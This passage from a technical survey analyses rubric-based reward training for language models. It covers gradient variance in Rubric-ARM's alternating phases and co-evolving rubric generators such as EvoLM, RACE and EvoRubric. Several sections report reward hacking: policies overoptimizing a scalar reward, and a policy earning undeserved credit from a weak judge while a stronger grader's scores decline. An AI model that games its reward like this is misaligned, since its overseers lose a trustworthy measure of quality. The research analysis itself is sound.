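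Each group of the judge's judgments shares one rubric, so the group mean is 0.9 for the strong rubric and 0.5 for the weak one. The judge's gradient variance is then $p(1-p)(2p-1)^2$, which is 0.0576 for the strong rubric and zero for the weak one, or 0.0288 on average.

| Gradient estimate | Generator's variance | Judge's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, as in the theorem | 0.165 | 0.0317 |
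| Mean subtracted | 0.0425 | 0.0288 |
| Mean subtracted and divided by the standard deviation | 0.202 | 0.32 |

The cancellation is complete only in this symmetric case. If the generator writes the strong rubric 80% of the time, subtracting the mean reduces the contribution of differences between rubrics from 0.0538 to 0.0092. The generator's total is then 0.0441, slightly below the judge's 0.0461. With very many equally likely rubrics, half strong and half weak, each with its own logit, the subtraction removes about 92% of the contribution.

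These figures are also based on the exact mean, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the mean of a small group is a noisy estimate. Rubric-ARM's generator writes six rubrics per prompt, so in the example the sample mean would have a standard error of about 0.19 around the true value of 0.7.

One defense of the theorem is that the group mean may be a poor value to subtract from the judge's reward. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the value that minimizes variance, which is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to outputs with larger gradient norms. In the example, this value is still 0.7 for the generator, but it is $1-p$ for the judge and would reduce the judge's variance to zero. The generator would therefore remain noisier if each model used its optimal value, but GRPO subtracts the group mean instead.

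Dividing by the reward's standard deviation reverses the order in the table. *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for social interaction, shows that this divides the gradient's variance by the reward's variance. When the judge is right 90% of the time, its rewards vary little, so its rare mistakes produce large updates.

This reversal is partly due to scale. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) notes that multiplying a gradient estimate by a constant changes its variance but not its direction. A fairer comparison divides the variance by the squared length of the true gradient. By this measure, the judge still has the steadier gradient. In the symmetric example, the generator's ratio after mean subtraction is 4.25. The judge's is about 1.2, or 2.1 if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation.

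Rubric-ARM also differs from the theorem in that its frozen judge decodes greedily while the generator trains. This makes $p(b)$ either 0 or 1, so uncertain verdicts contribute nothing to the generator's variance. If the judge is right with the strong rubric and wrong with the weak one, subtracting the mean leaves no variance in the two-rubric example. With more rubrics, the choice of rubric would still add noise, so the size of the gap would have to be measured.

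### How long are the gradients?

Xu and colleagues do not report gradient norms. They argue that the norms should be of the same order of magnitude because the two models write text of similar length with the same vocabulary. But their training settings allow 512 tokens for a rubric and 1,024 for a judgment. The judge must also comment on both responses under every criterion, so judgments are probably longer than rubrics.

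A rough calculation suggests that gradient variance may not matter much here. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) in effect assumes that the squared gradient norm is proportional to output length, so its variance-minimizing average weights each reward by length. Under this assumption, if judgments are twice as long as rubrics, the generator's gradient norm is about 0.71 times the judge's.

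The required ratio is close to $\sqrt{1-p}$ when $C$ is close to 1, which is usually the case because the average gradient tends to be much smaller than the individual gradients. A ratio of 0.71 is enough whenever the judge does better than chance with a rubric. If judgments are three times as long, the judge has to be right more than two thirds of the time.

The proof requires this for every rubric, but many rubrics early in training may leave the judge guessing. The theorem's conclusion requires only that the average over rubrics be positive, so it can hold despite some exceptions. Measuring both norms on rubrics and judgments sampled after warm-up would show whether there are too many exceptions.

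### The judge's written reasoning

The argument about length doesn't fit the theorem it is meant to support. In the formula, $u_j$ covers only the verdict, a few tokens at the end of the judgment, and the reasoning before it is held fixed. But GRPO trains the judge on the whole judgment. Two correct judgments with different reasoning move the parameters in different directions, so the judge's updates can vary even when its verdict stays the same.

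Let $v$ be the direction that makes a whole judgment more probable. With a fixed rubric and raw rewards, the judge's variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_j \mid b) = p(b)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|v\|^2 \mid \text{correct}\big] - \|\nabla_{\theta_j}\, p(b)\|^2$$

Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time and the gradients of its correct judgments point in mostly unrelated directions. The variance is then close to 0.9 times the average squared norm, but the theorem's formula gives only 0.09 times the squared norm.

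The generator's variance has the same form when its two parts are added together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_g) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[p(b)\|u_g(b)\|^2\big] - \|\mathbb{E}_b[p(b)\,u_g(b)]\|^2$$

In the worked example, this is 0.175 − 0.01 = 0.165. Once the formulas include everything both models write, the comparison depends mostly on which model has the larger gradient norm. That could be the judge if judgments are longer than rubrics.

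The theorem's conclusion might still be true because much of a judgment is predictable. The judge restates the criteria and follows a fixed template, and tokens it was almost certain to write contribute very little to the gradient. Writing a rubric may involve more open choices. Measuring gradient norms over complete outputs, rather than over the verdict alone, would settle this.

### The cached rubric

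The theorem also holds the rubric fixed for the judge but not for the generator. In the example, the judge's average gradient is 0.09 with the strong rubric and 0.25 with the weak one. Including this difference adds 0.0064 to the judge's variance. With the mean subtracted, the judge's total variance is 0.0352, still below the generator's 0.0425.

Caching hides this variation without correcting for it, because every judge update on a prompt uses the same rubric, even a weak one. Each prompt has its own rubric, so the effects of rubrics that are weak by chance should largely average out across thousands of prompts, but mistakes that the generator makes on most prompts will not. A researcher could test how much this matters by comparing the judge's gradient under cached rubrics with its average gradient over several new rubrics for the same prompts.

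### From noisier updates to a training order

Even if the theorem described Rubric-ARM exactly, it would show only that generator phases are noisier than judge phases, whichever trains first. To choose an order, a developer needs to know whether training the judge makes the generator's gradient more reliable.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give a standard bound on the expected improvement from one step of size $\alpha$:

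$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \geq \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)$$

$J$ is the objective, $\theta_t$ the parameters at step $t$, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the objective's gradient can change. For a small enough step, progress depends on both the length of the true gradient and the variance.

Suppose training raises the accuracy of the judge in the worked example from 60% to 90% when it uses the strong rubric. The table shows the generator's gradient with the mean subtracted. The last column gives the number of sampled rubrics needed to reduce the standard error to the size of the true gradient.

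| Judge | $p$, strong rubric | $p$, weak rubric | True gradient | Variance | Rubrics needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0613 | 98 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0425 | 4.25 |

The trained judge makes each rubric about 23 times as informative. Most of this gain comes from the true gradient being four times as long, which contributes a factor of 16. Lower variance contributes only a factor of 1.4.

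An untrained judge can also make the generator's true gradient favor the wrong rubric, as in the sales-email example, where the judge can't yet count words. Sampling more rubrics would then only make the mistake more consistent.

This is a stronger argument for training the judge first, but it depends on what the judge learns. If the judge learns to use rubrics better, the gap between its accuracy with strong rubrics and with weak ones grows. If it learns to answer correctly without rubrics, its accuracy might rise from 60% with strong rubrics and 50% with weak ones to 90% with either, and the generator's true gradient would fall to zero.

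Liu and Wang's setup would be suitable for testing this, since their generator trains against a fixed judge. A researcher could save judges from several stages of training, freeze each one, and measure the generator's gradient on the same prompts. Liu and Wang's reward also requires two valid judgments, so good rubrics would receive no reward if the judge had not learned the output format.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Rubric-ARM by an overlapping group of researchers, keeps the alternating phases. It assumes that the gradient's variance is bounded within each phase and proves that, when one model is trained while the other stays fixed, GRPO approaches a point where the gradient of a closely related objective is zero. It does not compare the variance of the two phases. Its ablations test a penalty on long rubrics and a scoring rule based on the judge's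 probabilities, but not the order of training.

### Does lower variance lead to a better model?

Lower variance in one phase does not guarantee a better final model. Chung and colleagues show this with a choice among three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with a 0.6% chance of picking the best action and an 88% chance of picking the worst. They compared two values to subtract from the reward, one 0.5 above the variance-minimizing value and one 0.5 below it, which produce the same variance.

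All 15 runs that subtracted the higher value from the reward reached the best action, but some runs with the lower value settled on an inferior one. Chung and colleagues prove that in a problem of this kind, the variance-minimizing value also sometimes leads to an inferior action, while a noisier choice reaches the best action with probability 1. When the value subtracted is below 0.7, trying the second-best action makes the policy more likely to try it again. A generator could similarly settle on a mediocre kind of rubric that works well enough to keep earning reward.

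Their proof concerns natural policy gradient, which makes very large updates after improbable actions, so it does not imply that GRPO will fail this way. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that subtracting a baseline helps natural policy gradient mainly by making its updates less aggressive, and that variance can remain unbounded even when training succeeds. *CoRPO* (2025) applies this conclusion to language-model training. GRPO also limits the size of its updates, which may protect a noisy generator from the worst effects.

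An experiment with language models also suggests that the difference between the theorem's raw rewards and GRPO's centered rewards may matter less in practice than in the formulas. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0 or 1 when training on science problems. A constant of 0 leaves the reward unchanged, as in Xu and colleagues' analysis. Both versions solved about as many problems on the first attempt as standard GRPO, whether the training set had 8 examples or 1,024. The paper argues that all three should behave similarly when the batch is large. This is reassuring for reinforcement learning in general, but the experiment didn't include a changing judge or generated rubrics.

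Using a larger batch is also an alternative to changing the order. In the worked example with raw rewards, sampling about five times as many rubrics would reduce the generator's variance to the judge's level. With the mean subtracted, about 1.5 times as many would be enough.

The evidence on the finished generator is mixed. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares trained rubric generators and reports an average score of 68.5 for Rubric-ARM's and 68.0 for Rubric-RM's, which had only supervised training. Rubric-ARM's generator scored higher on five of the nine measures. Reinforcement learning may therefore have improved the generator much less than it improved the complete system, but this comparison doesn't show whether noisy gradients were the reason.

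Measuring the gradients directly would be more informative. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* does this for other training methods by fixing a checkpoint and a batch of problems, sampling repeatedly, and comparing each gradient with a reference average. GRPO's error was mostly variance. Another method, OPSD, had low variance, but its gradients moved further from the reference as training went on, so low variance did not guarantee accuracy. The reference was also uncertain, with an estimated variance between 7% and 66% of its squared length.

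Applying the same procedure to Rubric-ARM would require running both training orders with several random seeds and taking measurements after every phase. If variance explains the benefit of training the judge first, the generator's gradient should be less noisy relative to its length in the judge-first runs, and the runs with the least noisy gradients should produce the most accurate systems. Running the generator-first order with a larger batch of rubrics would also help. If that closed the accuracy gap, noise would be a likely cause. If the gap remained with much larger batches, the untrained judge would more likely have caused it by rewarding the wrong rubrics.

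## Rubric generators that learn alongside the policy

Rubric-ARM and ReVeR fully train the rubric generator before any policy learns from it. The generator then stays fixed while the policy changes, and criteria that once separated good responses from bad ones may stop doing so. Co-evolution is meant to prevent this by training the generator and the policy in the same run.

### How a fixed rubric stops separating responses

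Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, and each response has the same independent chance of meeting each criterion. The table shows how often all eight responses in a GRPO group would get the same score.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Groups with eight identical scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 79% |

Nearly every group still has some variation in scores at 80%, but almost four in five have advantage collapse at 99%. The responses in those groups may still differ in quality in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

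A rubric can also be too hard. If each response has only a 5% chance of meeting each criterion, then in 29% of groups every response again gets the same score, this time zero. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed rubrics cause both problems because they are too strict early in training and too easy later.

Which problem occurs depends on the model. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 32,653 groups from the training of Qwen3-8B with their system, RACE. In 24.5% of the groups, all eight responses received the same score. That score was at least 0.8 in 95.5% of those groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

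The rubrics were also easy from the start. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 74% of groups around step 50 and in 76% around step 700. For a capable model with a small judge, saturation may therefore be a problem from the beginning rather than develop as the policy improves. But RACE updates its generator throughout, so this run doesn't show how quickly a fixed rubric would have become saturated.

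### Restoring differences without knowing which response is better

Updating the generator can make the scores vary again, but the resulting drift can also change which response scores highest.

In the sales email example, the email should be as short as possible. If every email mentions website speed, addresses shop owners and invites a reply, a rubric with only those three criteria gives them all the same score. Adding either a word limit or a criterion that rewards metaphors would separate the scores and end the advantage collapse, but only the word limit would make the policy write better emails.

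The generator therefore needs evidence about which response is better from a source other than the rubric it is writing. Rubric-ARM uses preference labels. Most co-evolving systems are designed to work without these labels and differ mainly in what they use instead.

### EvoLM

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses the age of a response as a signal of quality. The method assumes that the policy improves during training, so a recent response should be better than an older one to the same prompt. One Qwen3-8B model acts as both policy and rubric generator, with a different prompt for each role. The judge, Qwen3-1.7B, stays frozen.

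1. The policy trains with GRPO for 50 steps. Each step uses 64 prompts with eight responses per prompt, and the eight responses share one rubric. The judge gives each response a score from 0 to 1.
2. The generator trains with GRPO for the next 50 steps. For each prompt, it writes several rubrics, and the judge uses each one to score a recent response and a response from 20 to 100 policy steps earlier.
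3. The two phases alternate until the policy has trained for 500 steps.

The policy goes first, so its first 50 updates depend on rubrics from a generator that has had no special training.

If $y_{\text{new}}$ and $y_{\text{old}}$ are the two responses and $J$ is the judge's score under rubric $b$, the rubric's reward is

$$R(b) = 0.7\,\big[J(y_{\text{new}}; b) - J(y_{\text{old}}; b)\big] + 0.3\,F(b)$$

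$F(b)$ is 1 if the rubric is valid JSON with at least two criteria and positive weights that add up to about 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, a valid rubric earns 0.65 if it gives the new response 0.9 and the old one 0.4, −0.05 if it reverses these scores, and 0.3 if it scores the two responses equally.

Li and colleagues derive a slightly different reward from a statistical model that treats the rubric as a hidden variable explaining the preference. This reward is $\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope falls from 0.73 at $m = -1$ to 0.27 at $m = 1$, so the generator gains more from correcting a reversed order than from widening a gap that already has the right sign. The simpler reward used in training gives equal credit for both.

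The rubrics became more specific during training. On 100 test prompts, the share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% before training to 0.3% after. The share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained generator puts 80% of the weight on the criterion that the answer is 144.

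This strategy came from the generator's instructions, which call for such a criterion on questions with short answers and suggest a weight of 0.8. The generator's rubric for this problem already had the same criterion and weight by step 100, though later training may have improved the wording. Li and colleagues instead present the strategy as one the generator discovers because a small judge can check a number more easily than a proof.

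This kind of criterion also requires the generator to solve the problem. If it gets 140 instead of 144, the judge will reward responses that give 140 as the answer. The same model writes the responses, so it may well make the same mistake in them.

### Is the newer response really better?

Let $q$ be the probability that the newer response is better, and let $a$ be the probability that a rubric ranks two responses correctly. If the two are independent, the rubric agrees with the age-based label with probability

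$$P(\text{agreement}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The table shows this for a good rubric, which ranks 80% of pairs correctly.

| Pairs in which the newer response is better | Pairs in which the good rubric agrees with the label |
|---|---|
| 70% | 62% |
| 55% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% |

A useless rubric agrees half the time whatever $q$ is. If the policy has not improved, a good rubric has no advantage over a useless one, and the generator's updates are noise. If the policy has become worse, the good rubric gets a lower reward than the useless one. The generator then learns to write rubrics that favor whatever made the responses worse, and the next policy phase rewards more of it.

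Weak labels are likely in the first generator phase, when the policy has trained for only 50 steps and the older responses come from its first 30. Whether the newer responses are better depends on what the policy learned from the untrained generator's rubrics. Li and colleagues do not report, for any stage, how often the newer response in a pair was better.

In a rerun of EvoLM by Chen and colleagues, the policy's average over five benchmarks was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000, after another 250 policy updates. The increase before rounding was about 0.26 points. If exactly one of the two responses is correct in 10% of pairs, that increase means the newer response is the correct one in about 51% of those pairs. This is a rough estimate, because the benchmarks are not the training prompts and the policy may have improved in ways they do not measure, but it gives little support to the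 assumption that the newer response is better later in training.

Changing the age gap had little effect. The final policy averaged 68.6 with gaps of 5 to 20 steps, 69.3 with 20 to 100, and 68.9 with 100 to 300. One might expect larger gaps to help if they made the labels much more reliable.

Age-based labels can also reward changes unrelated to quality. If the policy's responses have been getting longer, a criterion that favors length will separate new responses from old ones very well.

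The trained generator did learn something about quality, however. Li and colleagues tested it on pairs of long answers that GPT-4.1 had graded using rubrics written by experts. On health questions, the small judge ranked 58.4% of pairs correctly with the trained generator's rubrics, compared with 53.0% with the untrained generator's and 52.5% with GPT-4.1's. On research questions, the figures were 59.3%, 57.2% and 51.0%. A generator that had learned only to recognize recent responses would probably not have improved on this test, though 58% is not far above chance.

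### How much co-evolution improves the policy

Li and colleagues compared EvoLM with other rewards by training the same policy for 500 steps with each. They also tested a sequential version, in which the generator finishes training before the policy starts. That version can't use age-based pairs, because the policy does not change while the generator trains. Instead, each pair has a preferred response that the policy wrote with a rubric in its prompt and another that it wrote without a rubric.

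The final column of the table leaves out HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, because its scores varied so much.

| Reward | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average, 12 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | Average of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 rubrics | 36.6 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 67.4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics | 26.2 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 67.0 |
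| Generator trained first | 46.0 | 68.3 | 80.2 | 67.2 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 86.2 | 67.7 |

EvoLM leads GPT-4.1's rubrics by 2.6 points, but about 2.3 of those points come from HumanEval+. On the other 11 benchmarks, all four kinds of rubric produced averages between 67.0 and 67.7. HumanEval+ scores also varied widely between versions of EvoLM. For example, they were 72.3, 85.1 and 76.6 with frozen judges of 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This irregular pattern suggests that chance has a large effect on HumanEval+ scores.

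The gap between the rubrics and the scalar reward model is much more convincing. It is still about 7 points when HumanEval+ is excluded, even though the scalar model was by far the best at judging preference pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the scalar model's poor result to overoptimization, a form of reward hacking. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they do not show how the policy's quality changed during that run.

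Only one of the 12 benchmarks, AlpacaEval, tests open-ended writing, which is the main reason to use rubrics. EvoLM's policy scored 42.2 on it, below the policies trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics (45.5) and the untrained generator's rubrics (45.9). The evidence for co-evolution in EvoLM therefore comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers.

Training the two models together beat training the generator first by 1.0 point. The entire gain came from HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval, and training the generator first did slightly better on average across the other ten benchmarks. The final scores show no lasting benefit from having the generator ready before the policy's first update, although this might be expected to give the policy a better start. The two versions also used different kinds of preference pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the pairs.

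The length of the phases made a small difference:

| Steps per phase | Policy's average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9 |
| 10 | 68.5 |
| 20 | 68.6 |
| 50 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 68.7 |

Li and colleagues explain that neither role has time to adapt when phases are very short, and that the rubrics fall behind the policy when phases are very long. The order of the scores fits this explanation, but the scores differ by at most 1.4 points, and each appears to come from a single run.

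Results with other models suggest that a generator's quality matters more than whether it adapts to the policy. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.8 when it co-evolved with its own rubrics. It averaged 46.9 with rubrics from the finished EvoLM generator, which was fixed and had learned from a different policy, and 45.7 with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Co-evolution also made the Llama generator slightly worse at judging preference pairs, lowering its RewardBench 2 score from 36.4 to 34.0. For OLMo-3-7B, co-evolution gave nearly the same average as rubrics from an untrained generator, 64.0 compared with 63.9.

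### Using correct answers to select criteria

When a problem has a correct answer, that answer is much stronger evidence than the age of a response. RLCER, from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, uses correct answers to decide which criteria may affect the reward. The policy attempts each math problem several times, and a frozen verifier checks every attempt against every criterion the policy has proposed.

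Let $v_k$ be the list of verdicts on criterion $k$ across the attempts, and let $z$ be the list showing which attempts reached the right answer. The criterion counts only if

$$\mathrm{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{std}(v_k) > 0$$

Suppose there are eight attempts, of which four are right.

| Criterion | Right attempts that meet it | Wrong attempts that meet it | Correlation | Counts? |
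|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the result by substitution | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| States what the question asks for | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Undefined | No |
| Switches method halfway through | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.5 | No |

The policy receives a reward for its final answer and credit for meeting the criteria that count. The generator's reward is the fraction of its criteria that count, plus 1 for valid formatting. A criterion that every attempt meets adds nothing to that fraction, so the reward favors replacing criteria once they become saturated.

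A criterion can easily pass the rule by luck when there are few attempts. Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, and four happen to meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. There is a 24% chance that at least three of the four that meet it are right, which would give a correlation of 0.5 or more. The rule also can't select any criteria when all the attempts are right or all are wrong, because the correlation is then undefined. A policy that fails most problems early in training would therefore often get no rubric reward.

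When the researchers removed the reward for the final answer and kept only the rubric reward, the policy's accuracy on math competitions still rose. When they replaced the rubric scores with random numbers, accuracy did not improve and fell suddenly around step 200, so the criteria carried useful information. The correct answers still determined which criteria counted, although the paper describes the rubric-only run as training without outcome rewards.

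The researchers also compared RLCER with a version whose generator earned reward only for formatting. In that version, the policy satisfied its rubrics more and more often, but the correlation between meeting the criteria and reaching the right answer stayed flat. With the full reward, the correlation rose and the policy's rubric reward fell, while accuracy was more stable and gradually became higher than in the formatting-only version. This is good evidence that rubrics become saturated when the generator isn't trained with the full reward. The fall in rubric reward is also a case of drift, because the policy was improving at the time.

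The final gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, compared with 34.8% when trained on final answers alone. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with both methods. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown the method works on tasks without checkable answers.

### Rubrics and collapse early in training

RLCER begins with supervised training because the researchers found that even Qwen3-8B did not always follow the instructions for both roles. EvoLM has no such warm-up. Li and colleagues report that more than 85% of its rubrics were valid at the start, and that the format reward kept 99% valid throughout training.

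Chen and colleagues got lower figures when they reran EvoLM. They tested the model on the same 100 prompts at five points during training. The step counts in the table include both phases, so by step 200 the policy and the generator had each trained for 100 steps.

| Step | Valid rubrics | Rubrics with overlapping criteria | Groups with identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 28% | 32% |
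| 400 | 87% | 16% | 27% |
| 600 | 99% | 23% | 27% |
| 800 | 95% | 21% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 23% | 44% |

Invalid rubrics were most common at the first test, which fits the idea that the generator is least reliable early on. Similarly, the share of valid rubrics in RACE rose from 73% at step 50 to 90% at step 700. But collapse was not clearly worse at the start. With only 100 prompts, the drop from 32% to 27% could easily be due to chance, and the highest rate came at the end.

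Invalid rubrics cannot explain most of the collapse either. At step 600, only one rubric in 100 was invalid, yet 27 groups had identical scores, so at least 26 of those groups had valid rubrics. The usual cause seems to be rubrics that are valid but too easy.

These tests leave out the first 50 policy steps, the period that matters most for an untrained generator. They also measure only whether scores differ, not whether the better response gets the higher score. A generator that wrote irrelevant criteria could therefore produce widely varying scores and do well in this table. To test for that, researchers would need to have people label pairs of responses from the first policy phase, then check how often the rubrics ranked them correctly.

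Rubric validity may also matter less than it seems, because EvoLM's policies did not consistently improve with more valid rubrics. In one version, the generator earned reward only for ranking the two responses in the right order, with no reward for format. By the end of training, just 23% of its rubrics were valid, yet its policy averaged 69.5, slightly above the standard version's 69.3. Rewarding the score margin instead, also without a format reward, left 67% of rubrics valid but lowered the policy's average to 66.9. Li and colleagues still call the format reward essential.

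EvoLM discards groups in which every response gets the same score and keeps sampling until it has 64 usable prompts, so it doesn't waste policy updates on exact ties. It therefore has to sample about 88 prompts to fill a batch when 27% of groups are tied, and about 114 when 44% are.

### Switching phases when the reward stops being useful

RACE replaces EvoLM's fixed schedule with rules that depend on the rewards. It uses the same base model and the same frozen judge, but treats each group of responses differently according to why its scores are close:

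1. If the scores vary enough, the policy trains on the group as usual.
2. If the scores are nearly equal and the responses are also similar in wording and meaning, RACE skips the group.
3. If the scores are nearly equal but the responses differ, RACE assumes that the rubric has failed. It skips the policy update and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses for training the generator.

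Scores count as nearly equal if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs in the group are tied. RACE starts with these thresholds and adjusts them during training. The rule about ties can discard useful groups. Suppose seven responses score 0.9 and one scores 0.2. Then 21 of the 28 pairs (75%) are tied, so RACE would skip the group even though the low-scoring response may be much worse than the rest.

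RACE switches from training the policy to training the generator when the running average share of groups whose scores are high and vary little reaches 40%. It switches back when the generator's average reward over five steps is hardly higher than over the previous five. Both thresholds adjust to keep policy phases near 25 steps and generator phases near 12, so phase lengths vary less than the term "event-triggered" suggests. When Chen and colleagues lowered these targets to 10 and 5 steps, the policy's average fell from 73.0 to 71.4.

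RACE does not assume that newer responses are better. It takes the order from the old rubric instead. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two stored scores and $m$ is the gap that a new rubric produces in the same direction, the new rubric's reward is

$$R = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1. For example, if the old rubric scored the responses 0.92 and 0.90, a new rubric that scores them 0.80 and 0.76 earns 0.8.

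This reward can sharpen the old rubric's distinctions but cannot correct them. If the old rubric scored the worse response slightly higher, a new rubric that correctly reverses the order loses reward. RACE has already classified the old rubric as a failure on that prompt, so that rubric's ranking is weak evidence of which response is better. The reward also stops growing once the new gap between the two scores reaches the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger. If the old gap was 0.1, a new rubric that separates the responses by 0.5 earns no more than one that separates them by 0.1.

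### RACE's results

Chen and colleagues report averages over eight benchmarks, along with the generator's score on RewardBench 2.

| Version | Policy's average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 71.3 | 46.0 |
| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Policy trains on every group | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Generator trains on randomly chosen cases | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Fixed 50-step phases | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
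| Thresholds that do not adjust | 72.1 | 47.1 |

RACE did better than EvoLM on all eight benchmarks. For the same number of policy updates, it needed 200 generator updates, while EvoLM needed 500. The version of RACE that sorted the groups but used fixed 50-step phases instead of the flexible schedule averaged the same as EvoLM, so sorting alone brought no benefit.

The EvoLM scores are those published by Li and colleagues, not those from the rerun. This probably matters little, since the two sets of scores were within a point of each other on the four benchmarks that can be compared. The choice of benchmarks may matter more, because the eight leave out HumanEval+, where EvoLM had its largest advantage, and AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing. RACE's results come from three runs, but the paper doesn't report how much they varied, so a lead of 1.7 points is hard to interpret.

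Advantage collapse did not increase during RACE's training, whereas it reached 44% in the EvoLM rerun. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one comes from groups sampled during training and the other from 100 fixed prompts. The average spread of scores within a group still shrank under RACE, from 0.073 to 0.064, so the rubrics gradually became somewhat worse at separating responses.

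### Co-evolution on open-ended tasks

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, apply co-evolution to medicine, writing and science questions without using correct answers. Their policy writes eight responses to a prompt, then reads them and proposes four sets of new criteria. A proposed set earns reward in three ways:

- A frozen copy of the original model checks each criterion for factual errors, unsupported requirements and overlap with existing criteria. The reward rises with the share that pass.
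- The reward also rises with the share of criteria that give the eight responses different scores.
- The set earns more if its scores correlate with the average scores from the other sets.

The third part depends on the majority being right. If three of the four sets for the sales email reward extra detail and the fourth correctly rewards brevity, the fourth earns nothing for agreement. All four come from the same model, so they may well share a bias.

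EvoRubric has two safeguards against drift. Half of the response's reward comes from a rubric written before training, which new criteria never replace. The frozen checker also keeps applying the original model's standards as the policy changes. The system stores up to ten useful criteria for each prompt and removes those that every response now satisfies.

Guan and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds and used a different model family to grade the final policies. The table compares EvoRubric with fixed rubrics and with rubrics that a separate, untrained model rewrites during training.

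| Reward used in training | HealthBench, 8B policy | Five-benchmark average, 8B | Five-benchmark average, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed rubrics | 38.9 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Rubrics rewritten by an untrained model | 39.5 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 56.3 | 61.1 |

Rewriting the rubrics with an untrained model was hardly better than leaving them fixed, so the quality of the criteria seems to matter more than how often they change. When the researchers removed the generator's training signal but kept the checks and the stored criteria, the HealthBench score fell by 3.6 points. That is a little over half of EvoRubric's lead over fixed rubrics, so the other parts of the system probably contribute too.

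This is stronger evidence for co-evolution than EvoLM provides, because the tasks are open-ended and the 6.2-point gain on HealthBench is many times the standard deviation across seeds (0.7). But the fixed rubrics came from the untrained policy model, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

Ding and colleagues' similarly named EvoRubrics updates both the policy and the rubric generator at every step. The two are separate adapters, small sets of trainable parameters added to one shared model, and both get supervised training first. The policy writes several responses, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every response with every rubric. Each response's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

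The generator's reward includes the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives to the responses. Ding and colleagues call the relationship between the generator and the policy adversarial because the generator has to keep finding weaknesses as the policy improves. But failing every response does not increase the generator's reward, because the standard deviation is then zero. With pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation is largest when half the responses pass.

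The standard deviation is the same if a rubric reverses the order of all the responses, so this part of the reward does not distinguish a good rubric from its opposite. Other parts do so by rewarding the generator if its rubric resembles an existing one for the prompt, and if the policy can use the new rubric to revise its responses and score higher on the existing one. The generator also earns reward for criteria that differ in meaning.

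A fully self-supervised version has no existing rubric, so the new rubric scores the revisions it prompted. A criterion such as "mentions a color" would do well under this reward, because some responses would meet it and the policy could easily revise the rest to comply. Ding and colleagues report meaningful gains even from this version. The reward alone does not ensure these gains, so they probably depend on the shared model's existing ability to identify reasonably well what a good answer contains.

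## When a stable reward measures the wrong thing

A reward curve tracks the judge's scores, which rise when the policy's responses improve but also when the policy gets better at earning undeserved credit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to the hard subset of HealthBench. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the reward on the training prompts averaged 98%, so a developer watching only that number would have had no reason to stop.

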